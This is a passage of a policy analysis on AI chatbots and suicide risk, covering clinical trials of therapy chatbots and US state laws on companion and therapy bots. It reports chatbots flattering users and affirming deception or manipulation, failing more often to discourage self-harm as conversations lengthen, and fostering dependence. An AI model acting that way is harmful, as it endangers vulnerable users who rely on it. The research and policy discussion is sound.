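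Professionals disagree about what a good response is, so the support workers' standard is not the only reasonable one. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly with one another. Professionals also miss danger. In a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services, staff had judged 88% to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact. A chatbot can't fairly be expected to foresee every suicide, but one that detects five warning signs in a single message and misses them when they are spread across 20 has a specific weakness that its developer could try to fix.

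The crisis rules in New York and California do not address this weakness because they cover only expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They would not apply to a student who, over an afternoon, mentions only lost sleep, missed meals and skipped classes.

Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation grows. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by having them write the next reply in 589 excerpts from the real chat histories of 18 users who had experienced delusions. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and this rose to 41.1% when 350 more messages from earlier in the conversation were included.

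A longer history might contain more harmful replies for the chatbot to imitate. After the researchers controlled for this, each additional 100 messages still reduced the rate at which the chatbot discouraged harm by about four percentage points. This is the best evidence so far that length itself weakens safeguards, but it comes from 18 unusually troubled users, and the model that judged the replies was about 78% accurate compared with human judgements.

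OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in challenging long conversations. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI's published chart for long conversations covers users who ask for instructions on self-harm or suicide, and a chatbot can refuse to give instructions without trying to talk the person out of it. In the main part of *DelusionEval*, with histories of up to 20 messages, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 facilitated harm to the user or others in fewer than 1% of relevant replies but discouraged it in only 63.2%.

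If long conversations are part of the problem, a reminder every three hours does little to help, because the earlier messages remain in the conversation. California's Adam's Law addresses length more directly by limiting how long children may talk to a companion chatbot and turning off its memory of past conversations by default. Neither Moore and colleagues nor the legislature tested whether an hour is the right limit.

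### Heavy use, loneliness and dependence

A chatbot might also contribute to suicide by gradually replacing the people who would notice that a user was in trouble, even if it never writes anything dangerous. To support this explanation, researchers would have to show that chatbots make people dependent or isolated, and that this leads to more suicides.

In the 2025 trial by OpenAI and MIT, participants who used the chatbot more each day reported greater loneliness and less socialising. The researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation, but let them decide how much time to spend on it. Heavy use may therefore have made people lonelier, lonely people may have used the chatbot more, or both.

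Experiments on sycophancy give firmer evidence about cause. Peart and colleagues describe a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults, in which those given a deliberately sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. JCOTS cites another experiment, with a representative sample of 3,000 people, in which uncritical affirmation from a chatbot made later conversations with people feel like more effort. The participants who received this affirmation were also less satisfied with their real social lives. Because the researchers assigned the chatbots, the participants' earlier loneliness is unlikely to explain the differences.

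The chatbots in such experiments may be more sycophantic than commercial ones, but commercial ones are sycophantic too. A study of 11 widely used models, also cited by Peart's team, found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

Studies of real users over longer periods describe more serious dependence but cannot establish its cause. JCOTS summarises a six-month study in which people who had started with practical tasks drifted into intimate conversations, and some became dependent or isolated. In another study, researchers read 318 posts from a Reddit forum about Character.AI by users who said they were 13 to 17. Some described starting with creative play or a wish for support, then using the app obsessively, losing sleep, doing worse at school and withdrawing from other people. Teenagers who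 use the app without trouble have less reason to post.

Experiments thus provide good evidence that a flattering chatbot can change whom people turn to, at least over a few weeks. There is almost no direct evidence that this change leads to suicide. It plausibly could, because isolation is a recognised risk factor, but some users may talk to a chatbot when they would otherwise have talked to nobody.

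Surveys suggest both harms and benefits. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 British adults for the charity Mental Health UK, 37% said they had used a chatbot for their mental health. Of those users, 9% said it had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide, 11% said it had given them harmful information about suicide, and 20% said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis. People are poor judges of what would have happened otherwise, so subtracting one percentage from another would not give the net effect. Still, the results make it hard to assume that chatbots either increase or reduce suicide overall.

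### Whether to legislate before the evidence is in

JCOTS concluded in August 2026 that there was little scientific evidence that chatbots' design causes emotional harm across the population. It attributed this to small and unrepresentative samples, short studies and the difficulty of separating a chatbot's influence from other influences in a person's life. Chatbots also change so quickly that a finding about one version may not apply to the next.

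JCOTS still recommended legislation because some users had suffered extreme harm and companies had not shown that they would ensure safety voluntarily. It also reasoned that companies hold much of the information researchers need, so waiting may not produce better evidence. As an example, it pointed to social media, where the evidence on children's mental health remains disputed after years of research. It cited advice to the British government that documented harm to individuals had been enough to justify rules for other unsafe products.

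The history of social media also supports a more sceptical reading. A 2019 review that JCOTS cites covered more than 80 reviews and major studies of digital technology and adolescents' well-being, and found only a small negative correlation in mostly low-quality research. A sceptic could say that legislators are again treating tragic cases as proof of a general effect, and that a restriction might increase deaths if chatbots prevent more suicides than they contribute to. JCOTS acknowledged the risk of adopting untested policies.

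The sceptical reading is a serious objection to laws that remove a product from everyone, because it is not known whether the product does more harm than good. It is a much weaker objection to a rule that a chatbot must not encourage a suicidal user, help conceal an attempt or discourage someone from seeking help. Such a rule takes away very little of value, and the chat records and tests show that the behaviour occurs. A legislator can reasonably support the rule without knowing whether chatbots have raised the national suicide rate.

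SB 796, one of the Virginia bills that JCOTS examined, would have required large chatbot operators to tell the attorney general within 15 days about any death, suicide attempt or psychiatric emergency they knew was linked to their product. Such reports would help investigators find dangerous patterns sooner, but chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, so a list of deaths cannot show whether more people died than would have otherwise. To find that out, researchers would need comparable data on people who used the same chatbot and lived, and on people who used no chatbot.

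## Do chatbots help people who have no therapist?

If chatbots relieve distress in people who would otherwise get no help, banning chatbot therapy leaves some of those people in worse health, and a state has to weigh that against the harm the ban prevents. If chatbots don't relieve distress, users lose little from a ban, even where therapists are scarce. A chatbot only has to be better than nothing to benefit someone who would never see a therapist, but even a helpful one can harm someone who would eventually have found a therapist, by delaying better care.

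### Who asks chatbots for help

In *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) report the survey that Aldhalimi cites. In February and March 2025, they asked 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 whether they had ever turned to generative AI for help with sadness, anger or nerves. About 13% had, and the rate was 22% among those aged 18 or over. Of all users, 93% found the advice somewhat or very helpful.

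The survey did not measure diagnosed illness, and its question was broad enough to count both a student with exam nerves and someone with severe depression as seeking mental health advice. The helpfulness figure also comes from only 112 users, of whom 73 chose "somewhat helpful" and 31 "very helpful".

McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed another 1,009 people of the same ages in November 2025. By then 19.2% had asked a chatbot for such advice. But the share of users who did so at least monthly was 42.8%, down from 65.5% in the first survey. Multiplying the figures gives monthly users as a share of all young people:

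- early 2025: 13.1% × 65.5% = 8.6%;
- November 2025: 19.2% × 42.8% = 8.2%.

Regular use therefore seems to have stayed about level while occasional use grew, though both samples are small enough for chance to matter.

Adults use chatbots this way too. Pew's figure for American adults is 14%, and JCOTS cites a UK AI Security Institute report in which about a third of respondents had used chatbots for emotional support in the previous year.

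High helpfulness ratings are weak evidence that users get better. People tend to ask for help when they feel worst, and many would feel better a week later anyway. A chatbot that flatters its users may also earn good ratings for bad advice, a possibility researchers raised in HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots*.

A trial of a chatbot for people going through a breakup illustrates the first problem. A month after a single session, users' scores on a scale of breakup distress had fallen by an average of 9.84 points, compared with 7.26 points in the control group, according to *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026). About three-quarters of the users' improvement would therefore probably have happened without the chatbot. Studies with no control group can't estimate this share. One of them, *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), followed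 299 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety for up to a year.

### The Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College ran the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI. They had been developing the chatbot, Therabot, since 2019, with continuous advice from psychologists and psychiatrists. According to *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), they recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list.

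Therabot prompted its users daily for four weeks. For the next four, users could start conversations but received no prompts. They spent about six hours with Therabot on average, which the researchers equated to eight therapy sessions. By the end, symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, and concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among those at risk of an eating disorder (Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025)).

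Almost three-quarters of the Therabot group were receiving no medication or other therapy, so the trial is directly relevant to people without a therapist. However, its percentages overstate the chatbot's effect because they describe the change in the Therabot group without subtracting any improvement in the waiting-list group. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, called the results comparable to outpatient therapy, but he was comparing them with other studies, since the trial assigned nobody to a human therapist.

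Applying the results to ChatGPT would also be a mistake. The Dartmouth team built Therabot on examples of good therapy, checked its conversations, and was ready to step in if a participant was in danger or the software answered badly. The app also gave users in crisis a button to call for help. No clinical team follows a ChatGPT user's conversations, and OpenAI designed ChatGPT for general use. Michael Heinz, the study's first author, said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health. Utah's law does not require such supervision of the chatbots it permits.

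### Why a waiting list flatters a treatment

A waiting list is a better control than none, since both groups have the same chance to recover naturally. But participants know which group they are in. Those who get the chatbot expect to improve and report their own symptoms, so expectation alone can improve their results. The chatbot group also gets attention and daily reminders. People on the waiting list may be disappointed, or may put off trying anything else because they expect treatment soon. Either reaction would make the chatbot look more effective than it would in a comparison with people who were free to look for help.

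Some of this does not matter to a person who would otherwise get no help. If hope and a daily reminder make someone less depressed, the relief is real. The source of that relief matters more when a state is choosing between policies, because a workbook or a weekly phone call might produce the same result without a chatbot's risks.

Trials with more demanding comparisons have had mixed results. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* reports that Woebot, an older chatbot, reduced depression moderately more than a self-help e-book did over two weeks. In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, a trial with young adults, anxiety fell in both the group that received cognitive behavioural therapy from an AI and the group that received it from peer counsellors, but neither did significantly better than people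 who received nothing.

### Kai, ChatGPT and Wysa

Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues reported the largest of the 2026 trials in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*. They randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks of Kai (a conversational AI platform), face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. They measured anxiety on a scale from 0 to 21 and depression on a scale from 0 to 27.

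Anxiety fell 2.15 points more and depression 1.99 points more among Kai's users than among people on the waiting list. Kai's users also reported greater well-being than either other group. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between groups. The advantages were still present three months later, but Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* pointed out that about 35% of each group had dropped out by then.

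Kai also beat group therapy on anxiety, by 2.17 points. That margin is almost identical to its margin over the waiting list, so the group therapy apparently did no more for anxiety than waiting did. On depression, Kai and group therapy did not differ significantly. Although the trial is good evidence that Kai was better than nothing for these students, it does little to show that Kai could replace an effective therapist. The paper describes Kai as best suited to supplementing other care or to early intervention.

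The most relevant trial for general-purpose chatbots is much smaller. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) recruited 147 English-speaking adults, none of them in psychiatric treatment. For three weeks, 44 were assigned to use ChatMind, an app built for therapy, and 60 were assigned to talk to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, three times a week for at least ten minutes. The other 43 received nothing and agreed not to use a chatbot for psychological help.

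Depression scores fell 2.67 points more with ChatMind than in the control group, and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT, on the same scale as in the Kai trial. Patients usually notice a difference only when their score changes by about 3.3 points, though some people can improve a great deal even when the average change is smaller. The effects were within the usual range for psychotherapy. Neither chatbot significantly improved anxiety, well-being or people's ability to function despite depression.

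ChatMind did not do significantly better than ChatGPT, but the trial was too small to establish that the two are equally good. Either could plausibly have been better by more than two points. Kuta and colleagues also treated the comparison of ChatGPT with the control group as exploratory and did not adjust it for the number of tests they ran. Their dropout figures are inconsistent, since they report that 60% to 65% of each group completed the final survey but also that just over half of all participants dropped out. Many participants came from a wellness app owned by ChatMind's parent company, and most already liked the idea of AI therapy when the trial began.

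A smaller pilot suggests that a general-purpose model may need better instructions. The pilot, reported in *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (2025), randomly assigned 60 Afghan women to plain GPT-4, GPT-4 instructed to be empathetic, non-judgmental and sensitive to trauma, or a waiting list. The women who used the instructed version improved more on anxiety and depression than both other groups. If larger trials confirm this, companies could make ordinary chatbots more useful to distressed people at little cost.

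The least encouraging result comes from patients waiting for a therapist. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026) offered the app Wysa to some people referred for talking therapy in London. Wysa drew on prepared exercises rather than composing its material freely. Over 12 weeks, depression scores fell by 2.62 points among Wysa users and 2.59 among the others. The team planned to recruit 480 people but randomised 76 and followed only 46 to the end, so the trial could have missed a worthwhile benefit. Both groups also averaged nearly six sessions of ordinary therapy during the trial, which may have left the app little to add.

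### What the trials show when pooled

Meta-analyses combine many trials by converting each result to a common unit, the difference between groups divided by the spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a moderate one.

*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) pooled 26 trials of all kinds of chatbot, mostly with young adults. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 trials of generative chatbots. Three narrower reviews cover chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy (*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*), university students (*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*) and depression alone (*Therapeutic Interaction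 Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*).

| Review | Benefit for depression | Benefit for anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.49 | 0.43, not significant |
| *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* | 0.40 | 0.03, not significant |
| *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, against inactive or low-intensity controls | 0.41 | 0.44 |
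| *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* | 0.46, with a margin of error that includes zero | Not pooled |

The five reviews agree fairly well on depression but poorly on anxiety. They include some of the same trials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent results would be.

The results behind these averages also vary widely between trials. Zhang and colleagues estimated that in a new but similar setting, the true effect on mental health problems overall could range from −0.85, a substantial harm, to 1.67, a very large benefit. The 14 trials they reviewed include students practising spoken English and patients about to have knee surgery, whose anxiety has little to do with lacking a therapist. Zhang and colleagues rated none of the trials as having a low risk of bias. They also found that trials with clearly significant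 results were about 3.5 times as likely as others to appear in their sample, although correcting for this did not lower the estimated effect.

Of the 31 studies in the review by Feng and colleagues, 18 tested chatbots that follow fixed rules and only three tested generative chatbots, which compose their own replies. The benefit for depression was most reliable for chatbots that choose from prepared answers. For generative chatbots, it was potentially large but too uncertain to count as established. A legislator who cites this review to support ChatGPT would therefore be relying mainly on trials of a different technology.

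The size of the effect also depended on the comparison group. Feng and colleagues found a significantly smaller effect in trials that compared chatbots with active controls, such as usual treatment, than in trials that compared them with waiting lists or information alone. They found no significant difference between chatbots and active controls. The review of university students found the same pattern, though it included only two comparisons with other conversational programs. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference by type of control group, but 14 trials may be too few to detect one.

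How long the benefits last is also uncertain. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a 2024 review that found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety after three months. The Kai trial is an exception, though its dropouts make the result less certain.

A chatbot designed for support is probably somewhat better than nothing for adults with mild or moderate depression over a few weeks or months. The evidence for ChatGPT is weaker. Banning honestly labelled products would therefore leave some people worse off, but the evidence doesn't justify treating these products as a solution to the shortage of therapists.

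### Minors and people at high risk

The main trials of 2025 and 2026 provide little evidence about children. The trials of Therabot, Kai, ChatGPT and Wysa enrolled only adults. Feng and colleagues defined "adolescents and young adults" as people aged 15 to 39, and only one of the 26 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed was exclusively about adolescents. Legislators who restrict chatbot therapy for minors, as California has in Adam's Law, therefore do not know how much benefit minors will miss, and companies that want to offer it to minors have little evidence of benefit.

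The same gap exists for people with the most serious illnesses. The Wysa trial excluded anyone with suicidal thoughts or moderately severe depression, and the Kai study excluded people with severe psychiatric disorders. These exclusions protect participants, but a good average result then does not apply to the users crisis protocols are meant to protect.

Kuta and colleagues reported no safety incidents or adverse events among the 104 people assigned to a chatbot, but the trial was too small to rule out uncommon ones. Even if the team had followed all 104 people to the end, finding none would be consistent with a true rate of almost 3% (a standard rule of thumb divides three by the number of people observed). A far lower rate would still affect a great many people at ChatGPT's scale.

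### Whether chatbots replace human care

Some users have no human care for a chatbot to replace. Therabot's researchers found many such people, and *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* reports that its participants had no access to formal mental health services. That paper appears to describe the same trial of Israeli students as the Kai paper. Researchers recruited all these people for trials, so the proportions do not apply to the general public.

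In the November 2025 survey of young Americans, those who had spoken with a physician about their mental health in the previous six months had nearly twice the odds of having asked a chatbot for advice, after McBain and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and other characteristics. Similarly, in an American Psychological Association survey that JCOTS cites, 35% of psychologists said they had patients who used a chatbot as an additional mental health professional.

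These figures are evidence against the idea that chatbots mainly serve people with nobody else to ask. They do not show that using a chatbot leads people to see a doctor or the reverse, since people in greater distress are more likely to try both. Speaking to a physician is also not the same as having a therapist, and some of these young people may have turned to a chatbot because the appointment led to nothing. Psychologists see only the people who reach them, so their observations leave out those who never do.

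The Wysa trial is a more direct test because the researchers could compare how much therapy each group received. Patients with the app averaged 5.73 sessions, and patients without it averaged 5.88. The chatbot did not noticeably displace treatment for these patients, but they had already been referred, and the health service was going to offer them therapy anyway. Someone who has never told anyone about a problem could more easily use a chatbot instead of making a first appointment.

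The possibility that chatbots delay care deserves attention because 63.3% of the young users in the November survey had told nobody that they asked chatbots for mental health advice. Some of them may have asked only because they could do so privately, but a parent or doctor who doesn't know about it has no occasion to suggest something better. To test whether chatbots delay care, researchers would have to follow similar people with and without a chatbot over time and record when each first sought treatment.

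A chatbot could also help people stay in treatment. Zhang and colleagues describe a study in which a generative support tool improved patients' attendance and treatment results. Rhode Island's therapy ban does not rule out such a tool, but Illinois's ban forbids one that communicates therapeutically with clients.

### When a chatbot is withdrawn or will not talk

The trials provide only indirect evidence about what happens to people who lose access to a chatbot. Their control groups went without one and, on average, did not get much worse. In the ChatGPT trial, the control group's depression scores rose by 0.64 points in three weeks, a change small enough to be due to chance. But these people had never relied on the chatbot, and waiting three weeks for a new app differs from losing one they had confided in for months.

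The small trial by Kuta and colleagues suggests that people who switch from a banned therapy product to ChatGPT might keep much of the benefit for depression, though they would lose any clinical safeguards the banned product had. Those who stop using chatbots might seek human care or go without, and how much a ban harms people's health depends largely on how many of them do each.

When a chatbot refuses to discuss suicide or depression, it is similarly unclear what the user will do next. They may call the crisis line it suggests, rephrase the question, open another app or give up. Ash's withdrawal from Illinois and Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for minors give researchers a chance to study what happens when people lose access. They could ask former users where they went for help and compare their symptoms with those of similar people who kept their access.

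## Do the laws reach the chatbots people use?

Most people who turn to a chatbot for comfort use one marketed for other purposes. JCOTS cites a 2025 report by the UK AI Security Institute in which only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support chose a chatbot marketed for companionship. In a 2025 British survey of 13- to 17-year-olds, 79% had used an AI companion, and their preferred "companion" was ChatGPT.

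Whether many state laws apply to a chatbot depends on what the company claims about it or designed it to do. Tennessee's law covers only claims, Nevada's ban covers systems "specifically programmed" to give care, and New York's first companion law covers systems designed to simulate a relationship. A company whose chatbot converses on any subject can argue that none of these laws covers it.

Illinois's act is harder to interpret. Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* described it as a ban on using "AI tools like ChatGPT" for therapy. But Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, said in IGPA's *Q&A with Sara Gerke* that the act stops companies from marketing AI as a therapist but that patients can still turn to ChatGPT for similar conversations. Rinehart called this a "regulatory blind spot".

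The dispute is about the Illinois General Assembly's definition of therapy as services "provided to" diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health. OpenAI could argue that it provides ChatGPT to answer all kinds of questions, and that any relief a user feels is incidental. The state could reply that OpenAI knows how people use ChatGPT, since the company has published an estimate of how many discuss suicide with it.

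The act's clause on reassurance and empathy applies only to licensed professionals, so it does not help the state here. Gerke's reading therefore seems better, though no court appears to have ruled on it.

### Whether companion chatbots need their own category

JCOTS thinks legislators should stop treating companion chatbots separately from other chatbots. It traces the risks to the language model and to features such as sycophancy and simulated empathy, which general-purpose chatbots share. Developers also train general-purpose chatbots to be personable. Anthropic has said it wants Claude to have a "warm relationship" with users, and in 2024 Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, described a future chatbot as a "companion" that would encourage and support its user.

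The commission recommends a definition that covers every AI chatbot, with exemptions based on risk. A company could earn an exemption by showing through a risk assessment that its safeguards work, or by limiting the product, for instance by ending conversations after three hours or giving the chatbot no memory of earlier ones.

There is a good case for treating companion chatbots differently from general-purpose ones, and part of it comes from the study of adolescent crises that JCOTS cites. The study covered 15 companion chatbots and 10 general-purpose ones. The general-purpose chatbots recognised the need for clinical help 90% of the time, compared with 40% for the companions, and named a specific resource 73.3% of the time, compared with 11.1%. These results give a legislature that wants to regulate the worst products first a reason to start with companions.

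Industry groups add that a broad definition burdens harmless software. NetChoice (2026), a trade association, told Hawaii's legislators that their bill could apply to customer service bots, tutoring tools and accessibility tools. The Business Council made the same complaint about an early version of New York's second law, which it said would cover coding assistants and language-learning apps. The Council asked for a definition that would "match the actual risk".

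But risk depends on how many people use a product as well as on how badly it behaves. Suppose that 100 people in crisis each write to a chatbot and that five of them, as in the British figures, use a companion app. At the failure rates in the same study, 77.8% for companions and under 20% for general-purpose chatbots, the expected numbers of inappropriate responses would be:

- companion apps: 5 × 77.8% = about 4;
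- general-purpose chatbots: 95 × 20% = up to 19.

The general-purpose chatbots would give as many bad answers as the companions if they failed only about 4% of the time. This estimate is rough because it combines data on British users and simulated adolescents, and because people who use companion apps may confide in them more often. Still, a law limited to companions could easily miss most of the bad answers.

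The two sides' arguments apply to different duties. A rule that a chatbot must not encourage suicide, or must refer a suicidal user to a crisis line, costs a tutoring company little and is useful in any chatbot a distressed person might use. A ban on remembering personal details or expressing affection makes sense for a companion app but could make a tutoring tool much less useful. Legislators could apply the crisis rules to all chatbots and limit the design restrictions to products that simulate relationships.

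A Virginia bill, SB 796, would have covered almost any chatbot capable of open-ended conversation, but only if its operator had at least 500,000 monthly users worldwide. That threshold would have exempted small businesses, but also small companion apps, which may have the weakest safeguards.

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), the state's second chatbot law, exempts a customer service bot only if it is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". This keeps a company from escaping the law by calling a general-purpose chatbot a shopping assistant. Under a literal reading, though, a bank's chatbot could lose the exemption by giving a suicidal customer a crisis number, because that response is outside its purpose. The attorney general could settle this by regulation.

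### One message to three chatbots

Suppose a 15-year-old girl sends this message to a general-purpose chatbot, a companion app and a therapy app: "I feel worthless and I don't want to be here any more. You're the only one I can talk to." All three use generative AI and remember earlier conversations, and no human therapist is involved. The companies know her age.

The table applies Illinois's therapy ban, Utah's HB 452, New York's two chatbot laws, and California's SB 243 and Adam's Law.

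| State | General-purpose chatbot | Companion app | Therapy app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Probably left alone. Unclear: whether comforting her counts as providing therapy | Probably left alone, unless the company offers a character as a therapist | Forbidden. Unclear: whether the company can avoid the ban by calling the app self-help |
| Utah | Left alone unless a reasonable person would believe it can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. Unclear: whether users' habits are enough to show this | Same test as for the general-purpose chatbot; a "therapist" character would probably meet it | Allowed. Must disclose that it is AI; the company may not sell what she writes. No duty to refer her to a crisis line |
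| New York, now | Unclear: must refer her to a crisis service only if it meets the definition of an AI companion, which includes asking emotional questions unprompted | Must refer her to a crisis service and say that it is not human | Unclear: same duties as the companion app if it simulates a sustained relationship |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | May not promote self-harm, discourage her from seeking help, flatter her or imply a relationship. No new duty to refer her | Same prohibitions, on top of the existing duties | Same prohibitions; may not imply a professional relationship or use what she said about her health in earlier sessions |
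| California, now | Unclear: needs a crisis protocol if it can meet a user's social needs, which it probably can | Needs a crisis protocol that includes referral; must tell her it is AI and suggest breaks | Allowed. Unclear: same duties as the companion app if it can meet social needs |
| California, from 1 July 2027 | If it counts as a companion: limits on time and memory, and a parental alert or direct crisis connection if the company finds an imminent threat | Same duties, without the doubt about coverage | If it counts as a companion: may not try to diagnose or treat her unless built for that and subject to FDA device rules and federal health privacy law |

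Neither the Illinois act nor Utah's HB 452 requires any of the three to give the girl a crisis number. Nearly all the leading chatbots would probably do so anyway, judging by tests Nepal and colleagues ran in September 2026. The lack of a requirement matters more for smaller products that nobody has tested.

In New York and California, a company's duties depend on how it classifies both its product and a user's message. The crisis rules apply when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, but "I don't want to be here any more" could also be about a bad week at school.

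New York's new law could also discourage useful follow-up questions. It bars a chatbot from asking a minor "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go beyond a direct response to what the minor wrote. If the girl changes the subject to her homework and the chatbot later asks whether she still feels unsafe, the company may be breaking the law. The company could argue that the question responds to her first message, but a cautious company might prevent its chatbot from asking, even though a counsellor would want to ask.

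The New York law may come close to banning the therapy app from serving minors. It has no exemption for health care, and an app that cannot build on earlier sessions or imply a professional relationship would struggle to provide a course of therapy. New York's legislature has not passed the separate bill that would reserve therapy for licensed professionals, but its law on companion chatbots may have part of the same effect for teenagers.

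### How Google has tried to shape the definitions

Companies have an obvious interest in where legislators draw these lines. In September 2026, NPR published an account of one company's role under the headline *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, from March, had already compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six closely resembled the law that Oregon had just passed, with three kinds of change:

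- Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots that sit inside another service.
- The bills limited injured people's ability to sue, and the most restrictive left enforcement entirely to the attorney general.
- The bills narrowed the circumstances in which a company must treat a user as a minor. Arizona's rules for minors, for example, covered only account holders.

Transformer reported that Google had supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the exemptions or Google's part in writing them. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, accused technology lobbyists of supplying full bill texts and using other groups to create an appearance of local support. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group that counts Google as a member, said he had not seen a model bill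 and that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it discussed individual provisions with legislators.

In February 2026, Google's representative, Nahelani Parsons, submitted testimony supporting Hawaii's SB 3001. The legislature published it together with Tolentino's (2026) *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs*. Parsons called the bill "thoughtful and effective" but asked for amendments, which were reminders every three hours instead of every hour, no private right of action, and a definition that left out guest users and AI built into other products.

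At that point, the bill covered chatbots integrated into other services. By mid-March, Transformer counted it among the five bills that exempted such chatbots. The timing is consistent with Google having persuaded legislators to make the change, but other companies may have asked for it too.

Parsons gave a reason for each of the main exemptions. Google Maps uses generative AI to suggest places to visit, and Google Docs uses Gemini to summarise long documents. Neither looks much like a companion, so the objection to the original wording is fair. But an exemption for any chatbot inside another service would also cover one that teenagers talk to inside a social media app. Transformer noted that the exemption could benefit Meta as well as Google. New York's test, which depends on whether a tool can discuss other subjects, separates these cases better.

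The argument for excluding guests is weaker. Parsons wrote that a company can meet the bill's requirements only if a user has logged in. That is true of parental controls and probably of time limits, but a chatbot can tell users that it is an AI or give them a crisis number without their logging in. If the girl in the example had used a chatbot as a guest, a law limited to account holders would have given her none of its protections for minors. Bagchi replied to such objections that a company cannot verify that someone is a minor without invading their privacy. That is a reason to make fewer duties depend on age, but not to exclude guests from a crisis rule.

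Google supports some chatbot legislation. Its paper *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America* calls for a federal law that would require disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient, ban gamified rewards for minors and require a protocol for questions about self-harm. According to Parsons, Gemini already had safeguards against simulating human relationships with users under 18, and referred suicidal users of any age to crisis services. Laws of this kind would require little new of Google but would force competitors to match it. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, who wanted a stronger bill in Hawaii, told Transformer that the bills would be "cementing the status quo".

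By September, five of the six states, all but Arizona, had passed chatbot laws. Some did so through bills other than the ones Transformer examined, and legislators may have changed the exemptions before the final votes.

Definitions were also in dispute in California. JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after legislators amended it at the industry's request. The amendments included exemptions for smart speakers and video games. Some analysts cited by JCOTS fear that the law's many exemptions could exclude mainstream chatbots.

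Small companies have a different complaint about who counts as an operator. Aidgentic, which builds AI tools for businesses on top of models such as GPT and Claude, told Hawaii's legislators that it could not guarantee the behaviour of a model it did not control, and that liability should fall on the model's developer. That would relieve a small firm of liability for problems it cannot fix, but the firm still decides whether to sell the model as a therapist or a girlfriend. JCOTS's proposal to cover both developers and deployers is a better fit, since developers control the model and deployers control how it is sold.

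### Enforcement under the new laws

There appears to have been no fine, official complaint or lawsuit under any state's therapy ban or companion chatbot law by early December 2026. Regulators may have opened investigations without announcing them. The laws are also new. Nevada's ban has been in force for 17 months, Illinois's for 16, New York's first companion law for 13 and California's SB 243 for 11. Most companion laws passed in 2026 have not yet taken effect.

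The clearest known effect of a therapy ban is Ash's withdrawal from Illinois in August 2025, before the state had taken any public action against it. IGPA's interview with Gerke, published a month later, also mentions that some apps had pulled out. A law can therefore change what companies do even when the state fines no one. But Ash openly advertised therapy, and companies that don't use that word in their advertising have less reason to leave.

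Gerke doubted that the maximum fine of $10,000 would deter companies and compared it unfavourably with penalties in the European Union. The Illinois act sets this maximum "per violation" but does not say whether offering an app is a single violation or a separate one for each user. A company with 5,000 users in the state could be fined up to $10,000 on the first reading and $50 million on the second.

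Enforcement also needs staff who understand the technology. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition told Transformer that attorneys general often have to ask for money before they can enforce such laws. In Hawaii, Tolentino, an enforcement attorney in the state's consumer protection office, asked legislators to fund a technologist who could evaluate technical evidence and help draft subpoenas. New York's new AI safety unit may help in that state, but a law that only an attorney general can enforce has little effect if the attorney general has no time for it.

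### What states have done with older laws

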